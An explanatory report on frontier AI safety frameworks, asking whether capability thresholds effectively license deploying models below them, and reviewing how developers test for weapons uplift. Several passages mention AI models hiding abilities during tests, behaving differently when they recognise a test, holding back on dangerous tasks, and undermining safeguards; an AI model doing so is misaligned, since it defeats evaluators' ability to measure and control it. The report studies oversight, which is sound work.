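# Do published capability thresholds license the deployment of AI models below them?

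## What capability thresholds are, and four ways they could license deployment

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies, called frontier safety frameworks, on the severe risks those models could pose, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The best-known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which describe a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards, restrict the model or stop. Safeguards are measures against misuse, theft or loss of control, such as classifiers that block requests, limits on who gets access, and security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Developers use thresholds to decide when to be more careful, but do thresholds also serve as a license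 to deploy models that fall below them, and does that speed up deployment?

Amazon worked with specialist outside firms to test Nova Premier, its general-purpose model from 2025, against chemical, biological and nuclear threat scenarios. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the evaluations put the model below the critical threshold for such weapons, and Amazon considered it suitable for public deployment. The catalogue presents these two conclusions together as if the second followed from the first. But the rule Amazon was applying is about models that reach a threshold, which Nova Premier did not. Under Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, the development team applies safeguards when tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, and Amazon said in its answers for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* that these safeguards come before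 deployment. Amazon also used the test findings to bring Nova Premier closer to its other responsible-AI goals, so the threshold was probably not the only basis for the decision.

### The if-then rule

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form of the rule as follows: if a model has capability X, its developer must have mitigations Y in place, and must delay deployment or development if Y is not ready. The paper's author helped develop the idea in 2023, so this is an advocate's account, but it is unusually concrete.

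In its main example, X is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In the notes' suggested figures, the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 percent. Y requires the developer to offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the coaching out of it, and to store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer who cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

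The Carnegie primer says such a commitment would reduce the risk "without affecting models lacking the tripwire capability". The license claim builds on that phrase. It holds that a published threshold makes deployment below it permitted, protected or accepted, and so faster. Read strictly, the primer says only that the commitment adds no mitigation costs for a model that lacks the capability.

Whether a model is below a threshold is always a judgment. The developer runs tests, weighs the results and records a conclusion. If the conclusion is that the model has not reached the threshold, that is a rule-out finding, and the model is a below-threshold model. The Carnegie Endowment primer expresses doubt that anyone will ever be able to rule out a tripwire capability completely, because tests can miss capabilities and later improvements can add them.

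Whether a model is below the threshold also depends on which threshold is meant. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), all three GPT-5.6 models count as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but none reaches the High threshold in AI self-improvement. OpenAI launched all three, with safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card covers the first of the company's faster Instant models to be treated as High in the same two areas. OpenAI had released earlier Instant models without that classification, and it continued the series with more safeguards.

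So crossing a threshold need not keep a model off the market. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two tests in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A developer first asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, the developer asks whether safeguards bring the remaining risk low enough to deploy. Developers can release models on either side of the capability threshold, but a model above it needs more safeguards. The Forum counts avoiding "premature investment in safeguards" as a merit of this if-then structure.

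Companies' safety frameworks contain more than capability thresholds. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' frameworks as they stood in December 2025. All twelve had provisions on deployment safeguards, accountability and updating the policy. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only seven included an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, and a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability is worth little without that step.

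### A short history

Anthropic (2023) announced the first of these policies on 19 September 2023, crediting METR, then called ARC Evals, with the approach behind it. Anthropic modeled its "AI Safety Levels" loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. Level 2 was for models with early signs of dangerous capabilities, including its own Claude 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed low-level autonomous abilities. In the policy itself, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. In the announcement, Anthropic also told customers that the policy would "not alter current uses of Claude" and that solving safety problems would be a way to "unlock further scaling".

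A week later METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) made the general case. METR wanted the idea to appeal both to people who sought a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, since both could accept a rule that halts development if good tests find dangerous capabilities and lets it continue if they don't. In an early copy of the post, *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, METR said more bluntly that it looked forward to policies that "don't prevent development when it's safe". METR revised the passage in October 2023, after readers worried that it presented such policies as a good substitute for regulation or for an immediate pause, and the phrase no longer appears. The designers still meant development to continue below the threshold, but it is much less clear whether they meant the threshold to certify anything.

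In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each company sets thresholds at which it would regard a severe risk as intolerable unless mitigated. If a model reaches a threshold, the companies promise to have processes for developing and deploying it further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Twenty-seven nations made a looser promise to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. Four more companies later joined the original sixteen, and by METR's count twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025.

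Legislators have since made parts of the practice compulsory, through the EU's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice must define tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. This matters for the license claim because every signatory who complies has a model below a defined threshold, whether or not the public can see that threshold.

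### Capability, compute and risk thresholds

Laws often use training computation as their measure, which is cruder than the measures in frameworks. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a law applies to a model or its developer. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations; California's law starts at 10^26. Developers can contest the EU presumption, and an analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu urges the European Commission to update the threshold and give them a quick and reliable way to do so. A model below a compute threshold is outside those provisions, but that is weak evidence of how dangerous it is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that smaller models may have harmful capabilities and larger ones only benign capabilities,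 and it recommends compute as a first filter at best.

A risk threshold limits the estimated harm, usually as a probability combined with a severity. Aviation regulators, for instance, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do this because they have long records of how aircraft fail. AI developers have no such records, so most use capability thresholds instead, which are easier to measure. One of METR's examples is OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

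Whether a threshold measures risk or capability affects how far it can license deployment. If a model really is below a well-founded risk threshold, somebody has estimated the harm from deploying it and decided to accept that much, which comes close to permission. If it is below a capability threshold, one ingredient of one kind of harm is missing. The Frontier Model Forum notes that capability thresholds alone can miss how people might use a system after release. The Seoul commitments made deployment conditional on *risk*, but most companies then defined their thresholds by *capability*. A reader who treats the two as equivalent can conclude that a model is acceptable to deploy when nobody has estimated the risk of deploying it.

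### What the rule leaves open

The if-then rule requires a developer not to deploy a model at or above a capability threshold without safeguards. It places no requirement on a model below the threshold, so the developer complies by releasing the model, shelving it, or adding the safeguards anyway. The rule alone does not imply that the developer may deploy the model, just as a city that requires sprinklers in buildings over ten storeys has not thereby approved every shorter building. That conclusion would also require that the thresholds cover every risk serious enough to stop a release, and that no other rule, promise or law forbids the release.

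People routinely make this inference in ordinary speech, often with some justification. They hear "if" as "if and only if", which linguists call conditional perfection. Suppose a sign at a concert reads, "If you are under 18, you need a parent's signature." An adult can rightly conclude that adults need no signature, but not that they need no ticket. In the same way, a below-threshold finding supports the inference that *this rule* does not demand *these safeguards*. The Seoul wording supports nothing further, since "only if" states a necessary condition for deployment and does not specify a sufficient one.

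In the first framework, Anthropic judged Claude 2 to be below level 3 but still listed duties for models of its kind: a published model card, an acceptable-use policy, a channel for reporting dangerous outputs, training to refuse harmful requests, and tools to detect misuse. Duties like these, which apply even to a model below the threshold, are called residual duties.

Anthropic was already selling Claude 2 in 2023 and needed no one's permission to do so, so publishing thresholds could not have given it that permission. If thresholds license anything, they must do so by changing how a company's staff, the courts or the public treat a below-threshold model.

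### Four senses of license

*Permission in the text* is the most literal way a threshold could license deployment. The framework, or a release decision made under it, would have to treat being below the threshold as enough for deployment. The wording would show this if it included a sentence such as "models below T may be deployed", but duties that still apply below the threshold, or a separate release decision that could still go the other way, would be evidence against it. Such a sentence would not create a legal right, but it could let a product team deploy a model without asking for approval.

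A company might instead gain *protection in law* through a safe harbor, a legal rule that shields a party from liability or penalty if it meets stated conditions. The evidence would be a statute or court ruling that reduces the liability or penalties of a developer that followed its framework and found its model below the threshold. If the statute offers no such protection and courts still let claims go ahead, this form of the claim fails, although a developer that mistakenly believes it is protected could still let that belief affect what it releases.

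*Habit inside the company* is harder to see from outside. After a rule-out finding, staff may stop discussing whether the model is safe to deploy, so that nobody asks about risks for which the framework has no threshold. Internal memos or staff testimony would be the best evidence of this. A short gap between the finding and the launch would prove little, since companies schedule these tests just before a planned launch. If a developer held back a below-threshold model for other reasons, that would be good evidence against the habit, at least in that company.

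The last way is *acceptance by outsiders*, in which regulators, customers, journalists and voters may take "below the threshold" to mean "safe". An experiment could test this by describing the same model to two groups of people and mentioning the threshold to only one. The OECD's catalogue entry on Nova Premier is a small example of how the message spreads. It puts a developer's finding and the word "suitable" together on an intergovernmental body's website, though this isn't evidence that anyone's opinion changed.

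These don't always occur together. A carefully worded framework could contain no permission and still encourage the habit, and a law could protect a developer whom the public distrusts.

### Faster than what?

Testing the "and so faster" part of the license claim requires a comparison with what would have happened without thresholds. Claude 2, for example, was a below-threshold model in wide use under the first published framework, but it was released before that framework existed, so the threshold cannot have sped up its release.

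The answer depends heavily on what would have happened without thresholds. If a developer would have released its models with no dangerous-capability tests, the framework adds testing, and its direct effect is delay. If a nervous developer would have argued over every release, or built expensive safeguards just in case, a clear threshold saves time on each model that falls below it. This is the saving that the Frontier Model Forum has in mind. If governments would have imposed a moratorium or strict licensing had companies not offered frameworks first, thresholds could have sped up the whole industry while slowing every company that adopted them. The readers who prompted METR's revision in 2023 had a similar worry.

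Slowing one company also may not slow the industry. If a threshold delays one company's model by three months and a rival releases an equivalent in the meantime, the public gets the capability at about the same time. In its 2023 post, METR considers what happens if cautious developers slow down and incautious ones don't. It suggests a clause that would let a developer continue if others' scaling becomes dangerous enough, provided the developer openly admits that its own scaling is no longer safe.

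Nobody can run this comparison cleanly. The twelve frameworks in METR's survey all appeared within about two years, while models were improving quickly and competition was intensifying, so comparing release dates before and after would not separate the frameworks' effect from the effects of those two trends. The eight Seoul signatories without a published framework at the end of 2025 make a poor control group because they differ from the other twelve in size, home country and distance from the frontier. For AI companies, the causal part of the claim therefore has to rest on indirect evidence about each of the four senses. Older industries allow better measurements because they have thousands of firms and decades of data on either side of a regulatory line, but applying those results to AI means arguing by analogy.

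## What company policies say about models below a threshold

At least one framework explicitly permitted deployment below a threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, said the company "may deploy or store a model" if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the existing capability thresholds that Anthropic's baseline safeguards, the ASL-2 Standard, remained appropriate. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to proceed "only if" they judged the remaining risk low enough, which makes low risk necessary for deployment but not necessarily sufficient. Because Anthropic wrote "if", meeting its condition was sufficient under the policy.

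### Anthropic's permission clause and its removal

Other passages in version 2.2 suggest the same reading. Anthropic explained that it would keep its strictest safeguards for the riskiest models "while affording more flexibility for lower-risk systems". The glossary reserves the stronger ASL-3 Standard for a model that "cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate", so a rule-out finding looks somewhat like a certificate. If Anthropic could not adequately protect a deployed model that had crossed a threshold, it would replace that model with one below the threshold.

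Anthropic could rely on this permission only after making a case that the model was below the threshold. It had to map the most likely routes to harm and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Its researchers had to try to bring out those skills using the resources a realistic attacker would have, and to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. If the company could not make this case, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, so a model that lacked the dangerous capability might still not qualify. A successful case went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, who decided whether to deploy the model and were not obliged by the policy to approve it.

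The full assessment applied only to models "notably more capable" than the last one to go through it. That meant at least four times the effective compute (a measure that combines raw computation with better algorithms), or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. For anything less, "no further testing is necessary", although the officer could still order some. If Anthropic finished a model four months after its last fully tested one, with three times the effective compute, it could rely on the older model's rule-out finding and skip an assessment it expected to take about a month. This is the clearest time saving in any of the texts, but only compared with fully testing every model.

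Anthropic has since dropped the clause. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, is the newest listed on the company's policy page, which was updated on 2 December 2026. No sentence in that version allows Anthropic to deploy a model because it is below a threshold. But Anthropic also gave up much of the prohibition that had made the permission meaningful. The thresholds are now in a table beside the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic "cannot commit to following" those recommendations on its own because competitors may not follow them. It does plan to keep its ASL-3 protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. It also writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases that none of its commitments cover, so the absence of a prohibition does not amount to a decision to release.

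In place of the clause, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models, including those far below any threshold. Each report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and if so why. Of the company frameworks discussed here, this comes closest to requiring a positive case for every model. Its weakness is that Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each release. A model significantly more capable than those already analyzed gets a separate analysis, but a modest upgrade could be on sale for half a year before a report covers it. Less capable models may also get little attention. According to the contents list of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the chapter on misaligned models starts on page 17 and has only about one page (page 75) on models other than Mythos 5 and "Model 2".

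### Frameworks whose rules start at the threshold

OpenAI used to name the levels below its release limit. Fortune (2025) described the old rule as barring the release of any model that presented more than a "medium risk", which a reader could easily take to mean that medium risk was acceptable. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April 2025, stopped distinguishing "low" from "medium", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Of the two remaining levels, OpenAI defines High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. The framework requires safeguards starting at High.

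A model below High no longer has a label, so nobody can quote a phrase like "medium risk" as reassurance. But the change also hides whether a model is just short of High or far below it.

OpenAI does not treat a finding that a model is below a capability threshold as a decision to release it. Under the OpenAI policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test reports, assesses the model's capability levels and recommends next steps. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

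The wording may soon change again. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

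Google DeepMind's and Amazon's rules also apply to models that reach a threshold. Stelling and colleagues graded version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. For models that reach the level for misuse, the framework lists protections that Google DeepMind's response "may include". Amazon's testing team must report to senior leadership any evaluation result that exceeds the threshold. This requirement does not cover results below the threshold, like Nova Premier's.

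A model crosses Meta's threshold only if it "would uniquely enable" one of the disasters in Meta's list of threat scenarios. A model that gives dangerous help could therefore be below the threshold because a rival's product already gives the same help. Google DeepMind similarly compares its models with "widely available" ones. Meta also aims to reduce the risk from a risky model to "moderate levels". It doesn't define "moderate", but the phrase implies that Meta considers moderate risk acceptable.

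Anthropic could use the permission in its old clause only after building a case that the model was far enough from the thresholds. A framework with no rule for below-threshold models requires less of a company, though it may sound more cautious. Once the tests are done, a team that wants to release such a model doesn't have to make that case.

### METR's template for less capable developers

The most literal license comes from METR, which helped to invent these policies. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is an example draft that developers well behind the leaders can adapt. A developer that adopts it declares its belief that a model is "safe to develop and deploy", as far as catastrophic risk is concerned, if it meets three conditions:

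- **General ability.** The model scores below a set figure on every listed test of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The developer sets the figures conservatively under the best results of early 2024.
- **Pre-Hazard Thresholds.** The model scores below a set figure on every listed low-cost test related to weapons, hacking and AI research. These figures are well under the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024.
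- **Training data.** The developer has not specially trained the model on chemical or biological data.

METR leaves the limits blank but supplies reference scores. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice biology test, human experts score 79 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4 percent. If a developer set its limit at 45 percent, a model that scored 50 percent would lose the exemption, even if it did poorly on everything else.

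A model that meets all three conditions is exempt from what METR calls the Frontier Measures. The developer does not have to test what an attacker could do with the model after obtaining its weights and fine-tuning it for harmful tasks. Nor does it have to get outside approval of a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before training a larger model, or meet the template's special requirements for protecting weights. The developer must still repeat the low-cost tests during development and before each deployment, publish the scores with each release, forecast when its models will reach the limits, and consult an outside auditor every three to six months.

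This exemption is reasonable for the developers METR has in mind. A model that does worse than the leading systems of early 2024 on every test probably adds little to what people could already do with those systems. METR concedes that simple benchmarks are "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities", and the third condition covers one case where they could mislead, a narrow model with special training in biology. There is no similar condition for hacking, so a model specially trained to attack software would lose the exemption only if its benchmark scores were too high to qualify.

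### Duties that remain below the threshold

The table gives the policies' wording and the main duties that still apply to models below a threshold. The entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon draw on passages that Stelling and colleagues quote and discuss.

| Framework | Position of a below-threshold model | Main duties that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Explicit permission, after a showing that the model is far enough below | Model card, usage policy, refusal training, misuse detection, basic security, retesting |
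| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No permission clause; a judgment of risks and benefits for every public model | Risk Report every three to six months |
| OpenAI, version 2 | No named level below High | Public test results and reasons for major deployments |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Rules address models that reach a threshold | No commitment to publish test results |
| Amazon | Rules address models that cross a threshold | Public model documentation |
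| METR template | Explicitly "safe to develop and deploy" if three conditions hold | Repeat tests, published scores, outside consultation |

Anthropic's version 2.2 has the most specific list of duties. Besides those in the table, Anthropic had to filter the data that customers use for fine-tuning, check that fine-tuning had not weakened the model's refusals, and pay outsiders who found universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that broadly defeat a model's safeguards. Microsoft promises to publish each model's risk classification and to retest at least every six months. Naver, a South Korean company, retests every three months or whenever performance has grown sixfold. Such schedules are uncommon. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies scores of 10 percent or less for committing to regular testing.

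Amazon, Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Cohere all list measures such as training models to refuse harmful requests and monitoring their outputs, but don't specify the capability level at which each measure applies. A company could therefore apply them to every model, or argue that a model below the threshold needs none of them. Companies can also fail to keep their commitments. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card.

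Anthropic once took on a duty that its policy did not impose. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but it still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. It explained that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like, and that it had promised such reports when it launched the previous model.

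Most of these duties concern disclosure, security and everyday misuse. They make a below-threshold model more burdensome to release and give outsiders something to check, which counts against the idea that such a model is free of all rules. But only a few make anyone ask whether the company should release the model at all. Anthropic's judgment of risks and benefits does so directly, and OpenAI's promise to publish its reasons for major deployments does so indirectly.

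### Hazards that no threshold covers

A rule-out finding says nothing about a danger for which the company has no threshold. The gaps differ between companies:

- **Cyberattacks.** In version 2.2 Anthropic promised only to keep assessing this ability, with tests "either pre- or post-deployment". The table in version 3.4 has no row for it.
- **Nuclear and radiological weapons.** Anthropic's version 2.2 thresholds covered them, but the rows in version 3.4 name only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI lists them as a research area without a threshold. Cohere left them out because it considers the studies of the risk immature.
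- **Persuasion and manipulation.** Anthropic judged persuasion too poorly understood to include in version 2.2. OpenAI handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind does track harmful manipulation.
- **Autonomy and concealment.** OpenAI is still researching models that work alone for long periods, copy themselves, hide their abilities during tests or undermine safeguards.
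- **Misalignment.** Google DeepMind describes its levels for this risk as exploratory and attaches no acceptance criteria to them. At OpenAI, according to the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment.

The gaps in OpenAI's policy follow partly from its rules for choosing which risks to cover. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Harm that builds up slowly and that people could later repair fails the last test, however large it grows. Dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure also fail, and a finding of "below the threshold" would be least informative for them.

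The gaps matter most where a framework grants permission. Read literally, version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to deploy a model that was excellent at hacking, as long as it was far enough from the thresholds for weapons and AI research. The assessment also required a compelling case that Anthropic had not overlooked any threat carrying substantial risk. That requirement would close the gap if it applied to every kind of danger, but Anthropic wrote it as part of the assessment for each existing threshold, so it is at least as natural to read it as covering only the dangers those thresholds address. The executives could still have refused to release such a model, but only on their own judgment, since the clause gave them no reason to refuse.

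Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies on their commitments to identify unknown risks, meaning dangers not already on a company's list. Nine companies scored zero, and none scored above 10 percent.

### How the frameworks scored

In a study published in December 2025 and later revised, Stelling and colleagues of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, graded the twelve companies that METR had compared. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each criterion from 0 percent (not mentioned) to 100 percent, with 50 percent meaning moderately addressed but with important gaps. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the first scoring and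 two others checked it for consistency.

Stelling and colleagues gave no company a high score. Anthropic scored 34 percent, for version 2.2 of its framework, and OpenAI scored 33 percent. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, came third with 24 percent, followed by Meta with 21, Google DeepMind with 20, and Microsoft and Amazon with 18 each. Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its peers would score 54 percent, so companies could close much of the shortfall by adopting provisions that already exist.

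The exact ranking deserves less weight than the broad pattern. AI Lab Watch, which looks at companies' wider safety practices, gives Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta only 5. Stelling and colleagues graded documents rather than conduct, and checked whether a provision exists, not how good it is. They acknowledge that a company could score well for defining capability thresholds and still set them too high to catch dangerous models. This seriously limits how well the grades can test the license claim, because a threshold that is too high also makes more models seem free to deploy.

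Ten of the twelve companies scored 50 percent or more for setting out how they decide whether to develop or deploy a model, which was the strongest part of their decision-making provisions. This counts against the claim, because most companies do describe a decision that comes after the tests. They usually leave that decision to executives, often in language too vague for an outsider to tell afterwards whether they had broken a promise.

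Defining how much risk they will tolerate was among the companies' weakest areas. All twelve scored below 25 percent, and Meta scored highest at 22 percent. Some describe the harm they want to prevent. For OpenAI, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI sets the figure at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But none of the twelve combines the severity of a harm with a probability, and none documents how it chose its limit. OpenAI's framework, for example, does not state whether the company would accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of such a disaster or only one in a million. So even a correct finding that a model is below every capability threshold does not show that the company has decided to accept the model's risk, because the company has published no limit to check that risk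 against.

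## How a model is judged to be below a threshold

No company can directly test whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon, because that would mean letting someone build one. Developers instead infer the answer from safer and easier tasks. They describe the attacker they are worried about, choose tests that stand in for parts of the attack, try to get the model's best performance on those tests, and ask experts what the results mean. An executive then signs off on a conclusion, which the company usually publishes in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. A mistake at any of these steps can lead the company to judge that a dangerous model is below the threshold.

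### The attacker and the baseline

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want to do and how far they would get without AI. For biology, the large developers had settled on roughly the same one by May 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), these developers ask whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources available to them.

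The Forum concedes that "significantly" is ambiguous, so developers decide for themselves how much help is too much. They also use different baselines. OpenAI measured a model's help against the tools of 2021, Anthropic against the online resources of 2023, and Amazon and Meta against whatever is publicly available now. Because of these differences, two companies could run the same tests on the same model and reach opposite conclusions. If the baseline is updated over time, each new model can also seem to add little even as the total help available to an attacker keeps growing.

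Anthropic's threat model for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was an attacker with a basic science or engineering background, money and up to a year, but no specialist expertise. Developers then look for the stages of the attack where such a person would probably get stuck. The Forum lists making a plan, acquiring materials and equipment, designing the weapon and releasing it, and adds that a model might do the biological research by itself. A single test usually covers only some of these.

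### What benchmarks can show

The cheapest tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that software can grade. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight companies' biological testing in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI. Benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's.

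One of the hardest tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory procedures, often with images. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. Anthropic considered the test exhausted by the time of Opus 4, because even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had outscored the experts. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, scored 56 percent.

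A model that does badly on such tests probably adds little danger, but Ho and Berg argue that a high score is much harder to interpret. Benchmarks leave out most of the complications of real laboratory work, and some have odd designs. In ProtocolQA, for example, the test's creators insert mistakes into published laboratory protocols and ask the model to find them, though a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Benchmarks worked well for rule-out findings while models were weak, but the leading models now pass most of them, and those results can't show whether a model is above or below the threshold.

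A model's score can also fall when its ability has not. On one of two long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, just under the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable, while two older models had scored 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 attributes the lower score to shorter answers, which skipped small steps that earn points in the grading scheme, and does not count it as a real decline. A company looking for reassurance could have taken the same score as evidence that the model was less capable.

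### What uplift trials can show

An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't, which comes closer to testing the threat model. For Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

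The internet group averaged 25 percent. People with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released alongside Opus 4, averaged 42 percent, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, or 2.53 times the internet group's score. Anthropic's analysis had put the acceptable limit at 2.8 times and the point of significant additional risk at 5 times. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided that the result was too close to the limit to conclude that the model was below the threshold. That was sensible with groups this small, because the ratio would have been almost 2.9 if the internet group had averaged 22 percent.

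As Ho and Berg point out, the upper limit works out to 125 percent (five times 25 percent), and Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores. If the maximum was 100 percent, no model could have reached that limit in this trial. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a raw gain of 0.8, would also have been out of reach if it means 80 percentage points. The trial could have shown that a model was acceptable, but it may have been unable to show that one was unacceptable.

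A trial like this one tests planning on paper. Every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic described text-based trials as much weaker than the real thing, because a real attacker also needs materials, persistence and practical skill. A laboratory trial would test some of that skill, but Ho and Berg note that it would exaggerate the danger if the organizers supplied equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, and understate it if the participants had less time and determination than a real attacker.

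Such trials are also rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a human uplift trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic, although Ho and Berg mention an earlier text-based one for Meta's Llama 3. For most models at that time, a finding that the model was below a biology threshold rested on benchmarks and expert opinion.

### Getting the model's best performance

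Evaluators try to get a model's best performance, a process called elicitation, by removing its tendency to refuse, giving it search and laboratory software, letting it reason at length, and rewriting the instructions after each failure. Developers often test a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse harmful requests.

Testing helpful-only versions can still underestimate a model's capabilities. On one of the virology tasks for Opus 4, Anthropic found that the finished models, with their refusal training, eventually outscored the helpful-only versions. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5 considered refusing or holding back on a small share of dangerous biology tasks, but Anthropic judged this too minor to change its conclusions.

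A model's test results also depend on how much time and money it is given. For Claude Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, Anthropic used a task in which the model designs RNA sequences and predicts how they will behave. Human specialists had two to three hours. The model had two hours of computer use and a million tokens (small chunks of text), which would cost a customer about $50. An attacker with a large budget would spend more. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers estimated that the specialists' pay was $150 to $250 an hour and that they had two to ten times the model's resources.

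Anthropic's results for Mythos 5 suggest that the reviewers are at least partly right. When Anthropic gave the model eight graded earlier attempts, 24 hours and two million tokens, it did better than in the standard test on every measure but one. Anthropic added the earlier attempts and the extra budget at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, but the model could clearly do more than the standard test had shown.

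Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that an evaluation gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but that companies often treat it as an upper bound. They add that companies mostly fail to allow for false negatives, where a model has a capability that the tests miss. A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently in it than in ordinary use, which weakens any conclusion from that test that the model lacks a capability.

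### From expert judgment to a published finding

No single test can establish that a model is below a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum recommends weighing all the evidence together, but says it is still unclear which combination is enough. Much of the judgment therefore depends on red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and then rate what they got.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to score the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few people in the world could offer). Two of the chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third expert gave it 0. The biologists' median was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4. The outside reviewers counted just three experts on chemical weapons and thought there might be fewer than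 ten experts in all. With so few experts and such different scores, the result depends a lot on whom the company asks.

Anthropic's specialists write up the evidence and collect comments from colleagues, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then makes the final determination. The published version is usually less detailed than the internal one because Anthropic withholds some biological thresholds and results that it considers too sensitive, though it shares its complete assessment with its outside testing partners. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is justified, but object that companies also leave out details that would not help an attacker, such as the range of possible scores.

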